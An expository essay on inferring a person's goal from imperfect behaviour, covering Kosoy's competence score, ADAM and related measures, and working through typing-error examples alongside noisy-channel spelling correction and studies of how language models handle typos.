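# Inferring a person's goal from imperfect behaviour: random slips, limited computation and hard tasks

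## How a graded measure of competence reads a goal from imperfect behaviour

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. For example, when we see someone at a locked door patting their pockets, we infer that they want their keys. Economists study a formal version of this problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists study one under the name inverse reinforcement learning. In both fields, researchers take a record of choices and look for a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number, under which those choices make sense. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares the two fields, describes their common aim as inferring the rewards behind the behaviour of rational "experts".

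That inference depends mostly on the assumption that the person is rational. Suppose a beginner at chess leaves her queen where a pawn can take it. An observer who assumes she plays perfectly has to conclude that she wanted to lose the queen, or at least didn't mind. By the same reasoning, a person who types "teh" wanted to type "teh". Each mistake becomes evidence for a strange goal, and a long record with many mistakes supports a very strange one. People are clearly not perfect, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites as proof that programs such as AlphaZero beat every human player. But it finds relatively little research on how to infer the rewards of boundedly rational agents, who do what they can with limited means.

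People also make different kinds of mistakes, which makes their goals harder to infer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) lists persistent false beliefs, poor planning, and biases such as time inconsistency. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who assumes this person acts optimally will conclude that they like smoking and do not want to stop.

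The common alternative is "Boltzmann rationality", which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes as the standard model of human choice. In this model, better actions are exponentially more likely, and one number sets how strongly the agent favours them. It allows for errors, but only errors that follow this pattern. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared observers who knew what kind of irrationality a simulated person had with observers who always assumed the Boltzmann kind. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences that the irrationalities themselves made. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid world, who can look at most four steps ahead, walks to the reward at the bottom because it is the only one in view. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the reward at the top can't be much better.

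It would help to be able to grade how well behaviour serves a goal without knowing in advance how the agent goes wrong. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of agents, has proposed several closely related measures that do this.

### The ingredients

At each step, an agent observes something and then acts. A history is the list of its observations and actions so far.

A **policy**, written $\pi$, is a rule that fixes what the agent does, or with what probability it does it, after every possible history, including histories that never occur. A chess player's policy, for example, covers the replies she would have made to openings her opponent didn't play. An observer sees only one history, so in practice they have to guess the rest of the policy from that sample. Everything below depends on how accurate that guess is.

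A **utility function**, $U$, represents a candidate goal exactly by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For example, the goal "win the game" becomes a function that assigns 1 to a win and 0 to anything else.

A **prior**, $\zeta$, assigns probabilities to the possible environments before the agent has observed anything. The chess player doesn't know how strong her opponent is, so the prior gives some probability to weak opponents and some to strong ones. A policy, a utility function and a prior together determine an expected utility, $E_{\zeta\pi}[U]$, which is the average of $U$ over everything that might happen if the agent follows $\pi$.

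The observer compares the agent with a **baseline**, $\xi$, which is a probability distribution over alternative policies. The choice of baseline matters a good deal. It might describe agents that press keys at random, or it might favour policies that a short program can carry out.

The **description complexity** of an object, $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that specifies it. A string of a million zeros has a low $K$ because a short loop prints it, while a record of a million coin flips has a $K$ of about a million. The value depends on the programming language, but switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator, so differences of a few bits mean little.

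### The competence score

The score itself takes one line:

$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\big[\, E_{\zeta\pi'}[U] \ge E_{\zeta\pi}[U] \,\big]$$

The competence score depends on the probability $p$ that a policy $\pi'$ drawn at random from the baseline serves the goal at least as well as the agent's policy, as measured by expected utility. The score is $-\log_2 p$ bits.

If $g = 0$, the share is 1, so every policy in the baseline does at least as well as the agent. An agent scores 0 if it is useless for the goal or works against it. A median policy scores 1. If $g = 10$, only one baseline policy in 1,024 does at least as well, and each further bit halves the share. An infinite score means that the share is zero and a random draw never matches the agent. That can't happen when the baseline gives the agent's own policy positive probability, since every policy does at least as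 well as itself. So a flawless player of a finite game still has a finite score, and the maximum score depends on how rare flawless policies are.

The formula has no threshold separating success from failure. An agent that misses its goal nine times in ten can score 30 bits if almost all the other policies in the baseline miss it more often. A mistake lowers the score only to the extent that it increases the share of policies that do at least as well as the agent. If an error doubles that share, from one in a million to two in a million, the score falls by one bit. The score also depends only on how the policies rank by expected utility, so multiplying all the utilities by ten, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change it.

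The idea predates Kosoy's version. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) counts the possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the total number of outcomes, and converts the fraction into bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. Outcomes also depend on luck, so a hopeless player can get full marks because the opponent fell ill, and a sound plan can get none because of a freak accident. Yudkowsky already noted that, given a utility function, one could instead grade a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans, as the competence score does.

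Kosoy defined the score within infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she developed with Alexander Appel. The theory treats an agent as a program that runs somewhere in a physical universe, and much of its mathematics is for determining which programs the universe runs. *Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent*, by a team that planned to study the definition, restates the original version, which uses a loss to minimize instead of a utility to maximize, so the inequality is reversed. *PreDCA*, an overview of Kosoy's protocol for using the score to infer what an AI system's user wants, writes it with utility. The physical machinery adds nothing for a chess player whose moves everybody can see. Kosoy advised the team to begin with the plain version, where the boundary between agent and world is given.

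### Goals that fit anything

The raw score can't pick out a goal, because every policy is perfect for some goal. For any policy, one can define a utility function that gives 1 to exactly the behaviour that policy produces and 0 to everything else. *PreDCA* gives the example of a table, which is extremely good at being the exact table it is. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) notes that a policy is optimal for this kind of contrived goal under any prior. It also notes that Armstrong and Mindermann have argued on such grounds that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function, a conclusion Kosoy rejects.

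What gives the contrived goal away is its length. Yudkowsky considers a coin that someone flips 30 times, with a random-looking result. Did a mind want that string? For the goal "exactly this string" the coin hit a target of one in $2^{30}$, so it earns 30 bits. But writing the goal down means writing the string down, and that takes about 30 bits as well. The goal has explained nothing that it didn't first have to be told. Subtracting one from the other gives the **net score**:

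$$g(\pi \mid U) - K(U)$$

For the coin it comes to about zero. For a short goal that the behaviour serves very well it is large.

The same calculation works for contrived goals in general if the baseline favours simple policies by giving each policy $\pi$ a weight of roughly $2^{-K(\pi)}$. Only policies that behave just like $\pi$ fully achieve the contrived goal, so their share of the baseline is about $2^{-K(\pi)}$ and the raw score is about $K(\pi)$. The program for the contrived goal is the program for the policy plus a short wrapper that checks whether the agent followed it, so $K(U)$ is also about $K(\pi)$ and cancels the raw score.

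Penalising complexity assumes that people are more likely to have simple goals, although their goals could in principle be enormously complicated. Some such assumption is unavoidable. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes that nobody can recover rewards and beliefs uniquely from behaviour without first making strong assumptions about them. The complexity penalty is at least not tied to any particular goal, though it does favour goals that are easy to express in the programming language used.

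#### From a score to a probability

Kosoy also proposes to read the net score as a probability. In the form that *Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent* gives it,

$$P(U) \propto 2^{\,g(\pi \mid U) - K(U)}$$

A goal that leads another by 10 bits is about a thousand times as probable. The formula looks like Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence. The factor $2^{-K(U)}$ represents the goal's probability before the observer saw any behaviour, and $2^{g}$ takes the place of the likelihood of the behaviour.

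Treating $2^{g}$ as a likelihood requires the further assumption that an agent with $b$ bits of competence picks its policy at random from the best fraction $2^{-b}$ of the baseline. The agent is then $2^{b}$ times as likely as the baseline to produce any given policy in that group, and it never produces one outside it. An observer who doesn't know $b$ and fits it to the behaviour will choose the highest value consistent with the behaviour, which is $g$, so the likelihood ratio is $2^{g}$. Averaging over $b$ instead, with every level of competence equally probable, gives nearly the same ratio up to a constant factor.

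But levels of competence aren't always equally probable, which a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* identified as a problem. If one knows in advance that any optimiser would reach at least 100 bits, then a result worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces such a result only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter compared the measure to a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. This objection seems right, and it applies to people. If a beginner gives away her queen, the observer can put it down to lack of skill, but if a grandmaster does it against a child, the observer should start to suspect that the grandmaster is trying to lose. The formula as written doesn't account for what the observer knows about grandmasters. Kosoy has called the formula her best guess after a short time's thought. She says she is far from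 confident of its specific form, but fairly optimistic that the definition of $g$ is close to correct.

#### Which baseline

The cancellation above relied on a baseline that favours simple policies. Yudkowsky's coin shows what happens without one. If the coin lands heads 30 times in a row, it scores 30 bits for the goal "heads" against a baseline of fair flips. The goal takes only a few bits to write, so the coin is classed as an agent that strongly wants heads. Yudkowsky answers that we don't need to say what the coin wants when we can just say that it always comes up heads. A baseline weighted by simplicity takes this into account. "Always heads" is a very short program, so a fair portion of the baseline already follows it and the surplus disappears.

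The same difficulty arises with people, on a larger scale. Over a long enough life, a person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to describe their brain. The goal "do exactly what this brain would do" then has a positive net score against a baseline of uniformly random actions, and quite possibly the highest score. An observer can still use such a crude baseline to rank a few short candidate goals, as long as goals like this one are excluded, but not to search over every possible goal.

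The simplicity baseline also has a flaw. One short program goes through every policy, works out the expected utility of each, and follows the best. Its length is that of the goal, plus the prior, plus a constant for the search. It serves the goal perfectly, so the share of policies that do as well as the agent can never fall below this program's weight, and the net score can't rise above a fixed constant, however brilliant the agent. In chess, the program would search the entire tree of possible games. It is a few lines long and plays without error, but it wouldn't finish its first move in the lifetime of the universe. Counting it as a simple alternative to a grandmaster is clearly wrong, and it counts as simple only because description complexity ignores running time.

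### Two relatives of the score

Kosoy met this difficulty in an earlier definition, which she calls goal-directed intelligence. It replaces the share of the baseline with the complexity of the policies that do as well. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there is some prior $\zeta$ and some utility function $U$ such that every policy $\pi'$ with $E_{\zeta\pi'}[U] \ge E_{\zeta\pi}[U]$ also satisfies

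$$K(\pi') \ge D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + K(U) + g$$

This means that no program can match the agent at this goal unless it is at least $g$ bits longer than the goal and the prior combined. The term $D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta)$ is a penalty on the prior that measures how far $\zeta$ is from $\zeta_0$, the Solomonoff prior, which gives some weight to every environment that a computer could simulate and more weight to those with shorter programs. The penalty is needed because priors can be contrived just as goals can. For example, if an agent believes that the slightest change in its habits will cause disaster, it is perfectly rational to keep them, whatever they are.

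At first Kosoy thought that description complexity alone couldn't support such a definition, because "the optimal policy for $U$ and $\zeta$" is always a short description. Later she noticed that the Solomonoff prior avoids this problem. It mixes environments that programs can simulate, but no program can compute the mixture itself, so the exhaustive search can't be run. The definition then makes sense even without a limit on computing time, but this helps little with chess, where exhaustive search is possible in principle.

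The version she built first deals with chess more directly, by charging for computation. It treats a policy as a program that prints out a circuit, which then runs step by step and turns observations into actions. Five quantities enter the cost:

- the length of the program
- the time the program takes to produce the circuit, and the memory it needs to do so (for a system that learns, roughly the cost of training)
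- the size of the circuit, which stands for the time each step takes, and the memory that running it needs.

The total cost $C$ is a weighted sum that uses the logarithms of the times. A blind search through all strings of $n$ bits takes about $2^n$ steps, so it adds about as much to $C$ as writing the right $n$ bits into the program. An agent then gets a high value when acting well has a much higher $C$ than recognising success. Chess is an example, since anybody can learn to recognise checkmate in an afternoon, but playing well is much harder.

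The other relative is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, which Kosoy set out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. It gives each policy a single number for how much it behaves like an agent, whatever its goal:

$$g(\pi) := \sup_{U,M} \Big( \min_{\pi':\, E_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U] \ge E_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U,M) \Big)$$

Here $M$ is a universal machine, in effect a choice of programming language, and $\zeta_M$ is the Solomonoff prior that goes with it. The minimum finds the simplest policy that does at least as well as $\pi$. The subtraction charges for the goal and the machine together. The supremum then picks the pair of goal and machine that makes the difference largest, which is to say the most favourable interpretation of the policy that isn't just a copy of it. When the prior is already known, Kosoy fixes it and searches over goals alone:

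$$g_0(\pi) := \sup_{U} \Big( \min_{\pi':\, E_{\zeta\pi'}[U] \ge E_{\zeta\pi}[U]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U) \Big)$$

The goals that reach this maximum, or come close to it, are her candidates for what the agent wants.

A policy always does as well as itself, so ADAM can't exceed the policy's own complexity by more than a constant. Kosoy interprets ADAM as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected utility under the Solomonoff prior, is uncomputable and scores infinity. Kosoy conjectures that policies drawn at random will almost always score low.

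*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also contains a variant of ADAM that replaces the minimum with the share of a simplicity baseline. This variant is the net score maximised over goals and machines. It can't exceed ADAM by more than a constant, because the simplest policy that does as well as the agent always contributes its own weight to the share. Whether the two are equal up to a constant is an open problem. They could differ by more than that if a great many long policies did as well as the agent and no short one did. Kosoy slightly prefers ADAM, mainly because she can prove more about it.

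| Measure | How it grades service to the goal | What it subtracts | What the observer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence score | Share of baseline policies that do as well, in bits | Nothing | Goal, prior, baseline |
| Net score | The same | Complexity of the goal | Goal, prior, baseline |
| Goal-directed intelligence | Complexity of the simplest policy that does as well, or its priced cost | Complexity of the goal, and the price of the prior | Only the policy, and prices in the priced version |
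| ADAM | Complexity of the simplest policy that does as well | Joint complexity of the goal and the machine | Only the policy |

The original sources use $g$ for two different quantities. In *PreDCA* and *Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent*, it is the raw score, before any penalty. In goal-directed intelligence and in ADAM, it is the score after the penalty. The difference matters because a policy can have a raw score of 40 and a net score of zero. *PreDCA* also has a wording mistake. Its formula counts the policies that do at least as well as the agent's, but the sentence explaining it refers to those that do worse.

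ADAM also ignores how much computation a program uses. A critic of the agenda observed that some very capable programs are short. One example is an explicit approximation to AIXI in which a fast-growing function sets how thoroughly the program searches, so that a few symbols specify an enormous amount of search. The program pursues its goal very effectively, but ADAM gives it a score near zero because its description is so short. Kosoy agreed, and said that she regards the version that ignores computation as a toy model and expects a realistic one to account for it. Human beings mostly fail for lack of time, memory and attention, so a version that accounts for computation seems right for them in principle, but it is by far the hardest to calculate. Anyone who wants actual numbers for a typist or a chess player will probably have to fall back on the plain competence score, with a baseline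 simple enough to count.

### Where the mistakes come from

A high net score means that a short goal fits the behaviour far better than chance would. It leaves open why the fit isn't perfect. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes this up in reply to the objection that humans have no utility function because experiments show them behaving irrationally. Kosoy doubts that much of that research would replicate. Her more interesting argument is that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and that learning about it makes them behave differently unless the matter is too small to be worth the trouble. If the mistake were part of what they wanted, pointing it out would change nothing. She therefore proposes to treat irrationality as some combination of three things:

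- limits on computation or information
- error terms that vanish in the relevant limit, for example as the agent gets more experience
- random noise, or some other effect that isn't part of the cognitive algorithm.

Other researchers have independently made the point about limits. *More Than Irrational* (2025) is part of the literature on computational rationality, which explains irrational behaviour as the result of rational techniques running on limited resources. The paper adds a general model of one such resource, memory.

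*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a no-regret learner, an agent whose average shortfall against the best choice shrinks to zero over time. An observer can in general recover only the agent's preferred action in each situation. Its second and third choices stay hidden, because nothing guarantees that its errors on the way to the best action reflect how much it minds them. The preferred action may well be enough to infer what somebody is aiming at, but it isn't enough to predict what they would settle for. The paper also criticizes the Boltzmann model as a description of limited ability, because a perfectly Boltzmann agent would have to know the exact value of every action to err in the prescribed proportions.

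The smoker fits Kosoy's list less comfortably. He has all the information he needs and believes smoking is a mistake, yet he lights another cigarette. This is hard to treat as noise outside the cognitive algorithm, because he does it twenty times a day and a short goal ("smoke") describes the pattern very well. Kosoy concedes that preferences which change over time may require extending the framework, but she would rather start with the simplest model and give it up only once it is well understood and clearly fails. That is a reasonable way to do research, though for now the theory covers people who make mistakes, and we can only hope that it also covers people in conflict with themselves.

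False beliefs can also distort the competence score, because it takes the prior as given. If the observer uses an accurate prior and the player has a mistaken one, the player's error shows up as low competence or, worse, as a different goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2025 study that traces professional tennis players' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs, and laboratory experiments by Mu and colleagues in which people's beliefs departed from Bayes' rule. ADAM and goal-directed intelligence can use a prior chosen to suit the agent, with a penalty in bits.

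An observer might face three kinds of failure, which correspond loosely to the items on Kosoy's list. One is the random slip, such as a finger landing on the neighbouring key. It follows no short rule and serves no rival goal, and it falls under what Kosoy calls noise. Another comes from limited computation. A bounded planner searches for a plan up to some limit and then acts on what it has found, so its errors are systematic and may look, for a while, just like the pursuit of a different goal. The short-sighted walker in the grid world is an example.

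The remaining kind of imperfect behaviour is failure at a hard task, which may not reflect any flaw in the agent. Even the best agent might succeed only once in a thousand attempts. Kosoy's vanishing errors are the closest comparison, since an agent far from the limit in which they vanish will fail often, but difficulty is a property of the task. The score accounts for this difficulty because nearly the whole baseline fails too. This works only if the agent's policy still does better than the baseline in expectation. With an all-or-nothing goal, a policy that succeeds once in a thousand tries ranks far above one that succeeds once in a billion. A policy with no chance of success ties with the worst in the baseline and scores zero, however hard the agent was trying.

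## Typing errors

Random slips are the easiest kind of failure to quantify. Suppose someone wants to write "definitely" but types "definotely" because the o key is next to the i key. Any reader can see what they meant, and the competence score should lead to the same answer.

### One wrong letter

The numbers here are illustrative and depend on some simplifying choices. The typist types ten letters without looking at the screen, so their policy is a string of ten letters. The baseline gives every ten-letter string the same probability. A string's utility is the number of its letters that match the goal word in the same position. Nothing about the environment is uncertain, so the prior has no effect.

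There are $26^{10}$ strings of ten letters, about 141 trillion, and it takes 47.0 bits to single one out. "Definotely" has nine correct letters. The only strings that do at least as well are "definitely" itself and the strings that differ from it in exactly one letter. There are 250 of those, because any of the ten letters can change to any of 25 others. So

$$g = \log_2 \frac{26^{10}}{251} \approx 47.0 - 8.0 = 39.0 \text{ bits}$$

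Perfect typing would have scored 47.0 bits, so the slip costs 8.

The net score also subtracts the bits needed to specify the goal. An observer with a list of 50,000 words can specify a word by its position in the list, which takes $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits. That leaves a net score of 23.4. The table compares this score with those of two contrived goals that fit the typing perfectly.

| Candidate goal | Strings that do as well | Competence score | Complexity | Net score |
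|---|---|---|---|---|
| "definitely" | 251 | 39.0 | 15.6 | 23.4 |
| "definotely", spelled out letter by letter | 1 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 0 |
| "definitely", but with an o for the second i | 1 | 47.0 | 23.6 | 23.4 |

The non-word isn't on the list, so the observer has to spell it out, which cancels everything it gains by fitting the typing better. The last goal keeps the real word and adds the slip as an exception. Stating the exception means picking one of 250 possible changes, which takes 8 bits, and the better fit saves the same 8 bits. The real word alone and the real word with the exception therefore tie or nearly tie, since the longer goal also needs a little extra to say that there is an exception. One typing can't rule out that the person wanted the o (they might be writing dialogue for a careless character). But both leading goals contain the word "definitely", which is what the observer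 wanted to know.

The intended word can still be identified when several letters are wrong. Its net score is 10.5 bits with three of its ten letters wrong, and drops to about zero only when five are wrong.

Counting matching letters is a crude utility, though. If the typist drops a letter near the start, every later letter moves up a place and nearly all of them count as wrong. Swapping two adjacent letters is a single slip, but it counts as two errors and carries a penalty of about 15 bits. Spelling programs mostly use an edit distance instead, which counts the insertions, omissions, substitutions and swaps that turn one string into another. With a utility based on edit distance, the penalty for a swap is about 8 bits, the same as for any other single error.

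### House and horse

The calculation goes wrong when the slip produces another word. If someone means "house" but types "horse", both strings are on the list, so the calculation penalises the wrong one no more than the right one.

Singling out one five-letter string takes 23.5 bits. The goal "horse" fits the typed string perfectly, so its net score is 23.5 − 15.6 = 7.9. For the goal "house", 126 strings do at least as well as the one typed, so the competence score is 16.5 and the net score is 0.9. The observer therefore favours the wrong word by 7 bits, or odds of 126 to 1. Anyone who saw only "horse" would make the same mistake, so it is hardly a flaw in the formula. But such errors aren't rare. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) cites estimates that 25% to 40% of spelling errors are valid English words.

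Observing more behaviour fixes the problem. Suppose the person tries to type "house" ten times and once types "horse" instead. The observer then sees 50 letters, or 235.0 bits.

- For the goal of typing "house" ten times, 49 letters are right. Only 1,251 strings do at least as well, and the competence score is 224.7.
- For the goal of typing "horse" ten times, each "house" has a wrong letter, so only 41 letters are right. About $10^{22}$ strings do at least as well, and the score is 162.0.

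Both words have a complexity of 15.6 bits, so the complexity terms cancel and the typing evidence favours "house" by about 63 bits. The single slip favoured "horse", but the other nine typings outweighed it.

People rarely type the same word ten times in a row, but an observer can usually see the rest of the sentence. In "we bought a horse with three bedrooms", the surrounding words easily supply the missing 7 bits. The calculation above can't use this context, because it treats every word on the list as equally likely.

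### The noisy channel

Spelling programs have dealt with this problem for decades, and their standard method is close to the net score. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, assumed that typists know which word they want and that some noise gets in on the way to the keyboard. Engineers call a link that distorts messages like this a noisy channel. Given a typed string $x$, the program looks for the word $w$ that maximises

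$$P(x \mid w)\, P(w)$$

The first factor, the channel model, is the probability that someone who wants $w$ will type $x$. The second is the prior probability that they want $w$. By Bayes' rule, the product is proportional to the probability that the typist wanted $w$, given that they typed $x$.

The program took words that a Unix spelling checker had rejected and listed every dictionary word one insertion, deletion, substitution or reversal away. It estimated $P(w)$ from word counts in 44 million words of Associated Press newswire. For $P(x \mid w)$ it used tables of how often typists drop, add, replace or reverse particular letters. It built these tables without errors marked by hand. It first treated all errors as equally likely, corrected the newswire on that assumption, counted the errors it had apparently found, and repeated the process with the new counts.

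The paper's example is "acress", which is one step away from six different words. "Across" is about six times as common in the newswire as "actress", but typing an e for an o is much rarer than dropping the t from "ct". The program gave "acres" a probability of 45%, "actress" 37% and "across" 18%. The original sentence described a "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour" had defined her, so the right answer was "actress". Jurafsky and Martin repeated the calculation with newer word counts, and "across" came out slightly ahead. When they also used the neighbouring words, "actress" came out ahead, because "whose" is about 170 times as likely to follow "actress" as to follow "across".

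Most typos are easier than this. In seven months of newswire, Kernighan and colleagues found 10,805 typos with at least one candidate correction, and about 65% of these had only one. To test the scoring, they took typos with exactly two candidates and asked three judges which word the writer had meant. In 332 cases, at least two judges agreed on one of the candidates.

| Method | Agreement with the majority of judges |
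|---|---|
| Channel and word frequency | 87% |
| Channel only | 80% |
| Word frequency only | 77% |
| First candidate in alphabetical order | 52% |
| Individual judges | 97–99% |

The judges had a line or two of context, which the program lacked, and were very reluctant to choose without it. Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, added neighbouring words to the program and found that these helped, but only with careful estimates of the probability of unseen word combinations. Some of the estimation methods they tried were useless.

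#### How it compares with the net score

For a single word, the net score turns out to be a noisy-channel calculation with very crude ingredients. The score for "definitely" can be written as

$$g - K = \log_2 \frac{1}{251} + \log_2 \frac{1}{50{,}000} + 47.0$$

The first term is the logarithm of a channel probability, where the channel is equally likely to produce any of the 251 strings with at most one wrong letter. The second is the logarithm of a word probability, with all words equally likely. The 47.0 is the same for every candidate of that length, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

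This crude version would do badly on the newswire test. Whenever a typo is one substituted letter away from two words, their net scores tie and the observer has to guess, which is roughly what the alphabetical method does. The complexity term is easy to improve by giving common words shorter codes. The code for a word with probability $P(w)$ is then about $-\log_2 P(w)$ bits long, and the penalty matches the noisy channel's word probability exactly. Improving the other term requires information about how people mistype.

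The noisy channel model can also handle slips that produce real words, as long as it includes the possibility that the typist made no mistake. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "two of thew", where "thew" is a rare word for muscular strength. They assume that people type 95% of words correctly. The channel then makes "thew" more likely than "the" by about 17 bits, but the words "two of" make "the" more likely by about 22, so "the" is more likely overall by about 5 bits. If the error rate were low enough, "thew" would be more likely, because the observer would have more reason to trust what the person typed.

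Programs tend to overcorrect by replacing rare words, such as names, with common ones. Many therefore change a word only when the correction scores higher by more than some threshold. They may also multiply $\log P(w)$ by a weight that engineers tune on test data, because the two estimates aren't equally reliable. The net score has no such weight, so one bit of complexity always cancels one bit of competence, which is right only if both quantities are accurate.

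*LipSpell* (Araujo, 2026) builds on this approach. It scores each candidate by its frequency, minus three weighted distances for spelling, sound and key position. Its first guess is right for 77% of a set of errors by learners of English, but for only 32% of a set by British schoolchildren. It accepts any string already in its dictionary, so it would leave "horse" unchanged.

### How people mistype

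*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of typing on ordinary keyboards. In it, 168,960 volunteers each copied 15 English sentences. They came from a typing-test website and were mostly young, so they probably don't represent all typists. On average they left 1.17% of characters wrong. A more detailed analysis of 783 of them, which also counted corrected errors, found substitutions in 1.65% of characters, omissions in 0.80% and insertions in 0.67%. The slowest typists in that group made over four times as many substitutions as the fastest.

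Older studies found that professional typists made more insertions and omissions than substitutions, while novices at the time did the opposite. People seem to be less accurate on phones. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues) reports an uncorrected error rate of 2.3% among 37,370 volunteers.

We can redo the house and horse calculation with a realistic error rate by assuming that a typist substitutes a wrong letter 1.65% of the time, with all 25 wrong letters equally likely. One typing of "horse" then favours "horse" by 10.5 bits, where the net score gave 7. Ten typings with one slip favour "house" by 84 bits, where the net score gave 63. The evidence is stronger in both cases because the fixed rate includes what the observer knows about the person's skill, which the competence score leaves out, as with the grandmaster. If "horse" were the goal in the ten typings,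 the typist would have got 9 letters out of 50 wrong, which is hard to believe at an error rate of 1.65%.

The volunteers also pressed Backspace or Delete about 2.3 times per sentence. These keypresses are some of the best evidence about what they wanted, and the finished text doesn't show them. A policy includes what someone does after noticing "horse" on the screen, and they will often fix it if they wanted "house" but not if they wanted "horse". An error that stays in the text is much weaker evidence, since the typist may not have noticed it or cared.

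#### Which wrong key

When people hit a wrong key, it is usually close to the right one. Grudin (1983), in *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing*, analysed a large collection of typing errors gathered by Lessenberry. The typist had hit the key immediately to the left or right in 43% of the errors, and a neighbour in the same column in another 15%. Grudin found that the most common substitution after neighbouring keys was the mirror-image key, which the same finger of the other hand would press. For example, someone might type "horse" for "house" because r and u are mirror images on a standard keyboard. A program that measures only the distance between keys would not link these two, because they are three keys apart.

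Errors in published text look different. In the newswire tables of Kernighan and colleagues, typists put an a in place of a correct i 118 times but an o only 25 times, although o is next to i and a is on the other side of the keyboard. The most common substitutions are e for a and a for e. These look like mistakes about how words are spelled. Writers notice many of their own finger slips, but someone who thinks a word has an a in it will reread it and see nothing wrong.

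In *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a model that includes several such causes. They divide errors into slips (the finger doesn't do what the person intended), lapses (the person forgets a step) and mistakes (the person acts on a false belief). Their simulated user has imprecise fingers, an imperfect memory of what it has typed, and imperfect eyesight for proofreading. Moving faster makes the finger less precise, so it hits neighbouring keys, and also makes accidental double taps and swapped letters more likely. The model reproduced the main features of real error distributions, including those of older people and people with Parkinson's disease. The earlier model they compared it with covered only finger slips and reproduced a small part of them.

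### Patterned errors and rival goals

Neighbouring-key errors follow the layout of the keyboard, so a slip is more likely to land on some keys than others. This pattern is not evidence for any goal that leaves out the intended word, because the layout only predicts where a slip will land relative to the key the typist meant to hit. To explain the o in "definotely", for example, an observer has to start from the i in "definitely".

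Slips would serve a different goal only if they consistently led towards it. Someone who types "definitely" many times might produce "definotely", "defunitely" and "definitelu". Each error substitutes a neighbouring key at a different position in the word, so no other string is as close to all three as "definitely" is.

By contrast, some people type "definately" every time. A single instance looks exactly like a slip, with one wrong letter out of ten and the same net scores as in the first table. After ten identical typings, the goal "definitely" has a net score of about 364 bits, while the goal "definitely, but with an a for the second i" has about 446. The exception lowers the second goal's score by 8 bits once, but raises it with every typing. So the observer correctly concludes that the person means to type an a, which they do because they believe the word is spelled that way. To get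 from the intended string back to the intended word, the observer has to allow for false beliefs about spelling. A corrector that takes sound into account, as Araujo's does, in effect does this.

A physical pattern can still mislead an observer who doesn't take it into account. Suppose a typist's hands rest one key too far to the right, so that "house" comes out as "jpidr". Every letter is wrong, so the competence score for "house" is zero. If the observer can describe the keyboard in few bits, the goal "house, moved one key to the right" fits perfectly and scores highest. Ordinary slips cause a milder version of the same problem. If a key's two neighbours in the same row account for 43% of wrong letters, it takes about 2.2 bits to name one of them, compared with 4.6 bits to name any of 25 letters. The exception in the first table then takes 2.4 fewer bits to describe than it gains. The layout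 itself takes up to 88 bits to describe, so one slip doesn't gain enough to make up for that, but a long record could. The problem arises because the uniform baseline ignores the keyboard layout. Once the baseline or the channel model includes the layout, neighbouring-key errors are no longer surprising and don't need a goal to explain them.

The number of errors a person makes can still be evidence of what they want. As Shi and colleagues point out, people can reduce their errors by slowing down and checking more, and someone who just wants to send a quick message may not bother. A text full of typos is therefore some evidence that the writer valued speed over accuracy, but not that they wanted to say anything different.

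### Language models reading mistyped text

Language models learn from human writing, typos included, so they could in principle learn both the channel and the context without anyone specifying either. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews earlier tests and describes GPT-4, a model from 2023, as approaching human resilience to misspellings. More recent studies have mostly tested small open models, so their results are best treated as a lower limit on what current systems can do. These studies also measure whether a model answers a mistyped question correctly, which only indirectly tests whether it recovered the intended words.

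Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters. With about one typo for every ten words, the instruction-tuned models' scores fell by roughly 4% to 10%. The drop was larger for mathematical reasoning than for simple classification.

Zhao and colleagues also compared typos that follow the keyboard layout with typos that ignore it. On school-level maths problems with about seven typos for every ten words, one model got 39% right when the typos followed the layout and 12% when they didn't. The difference was much smaller or absent on some other tasks, particularly with few typos. They suggest that the model's training data contained similar human typos. If so, a physical pattern in the errors makes the intended text easier to recover, as expected for a reader with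 a good channel model.

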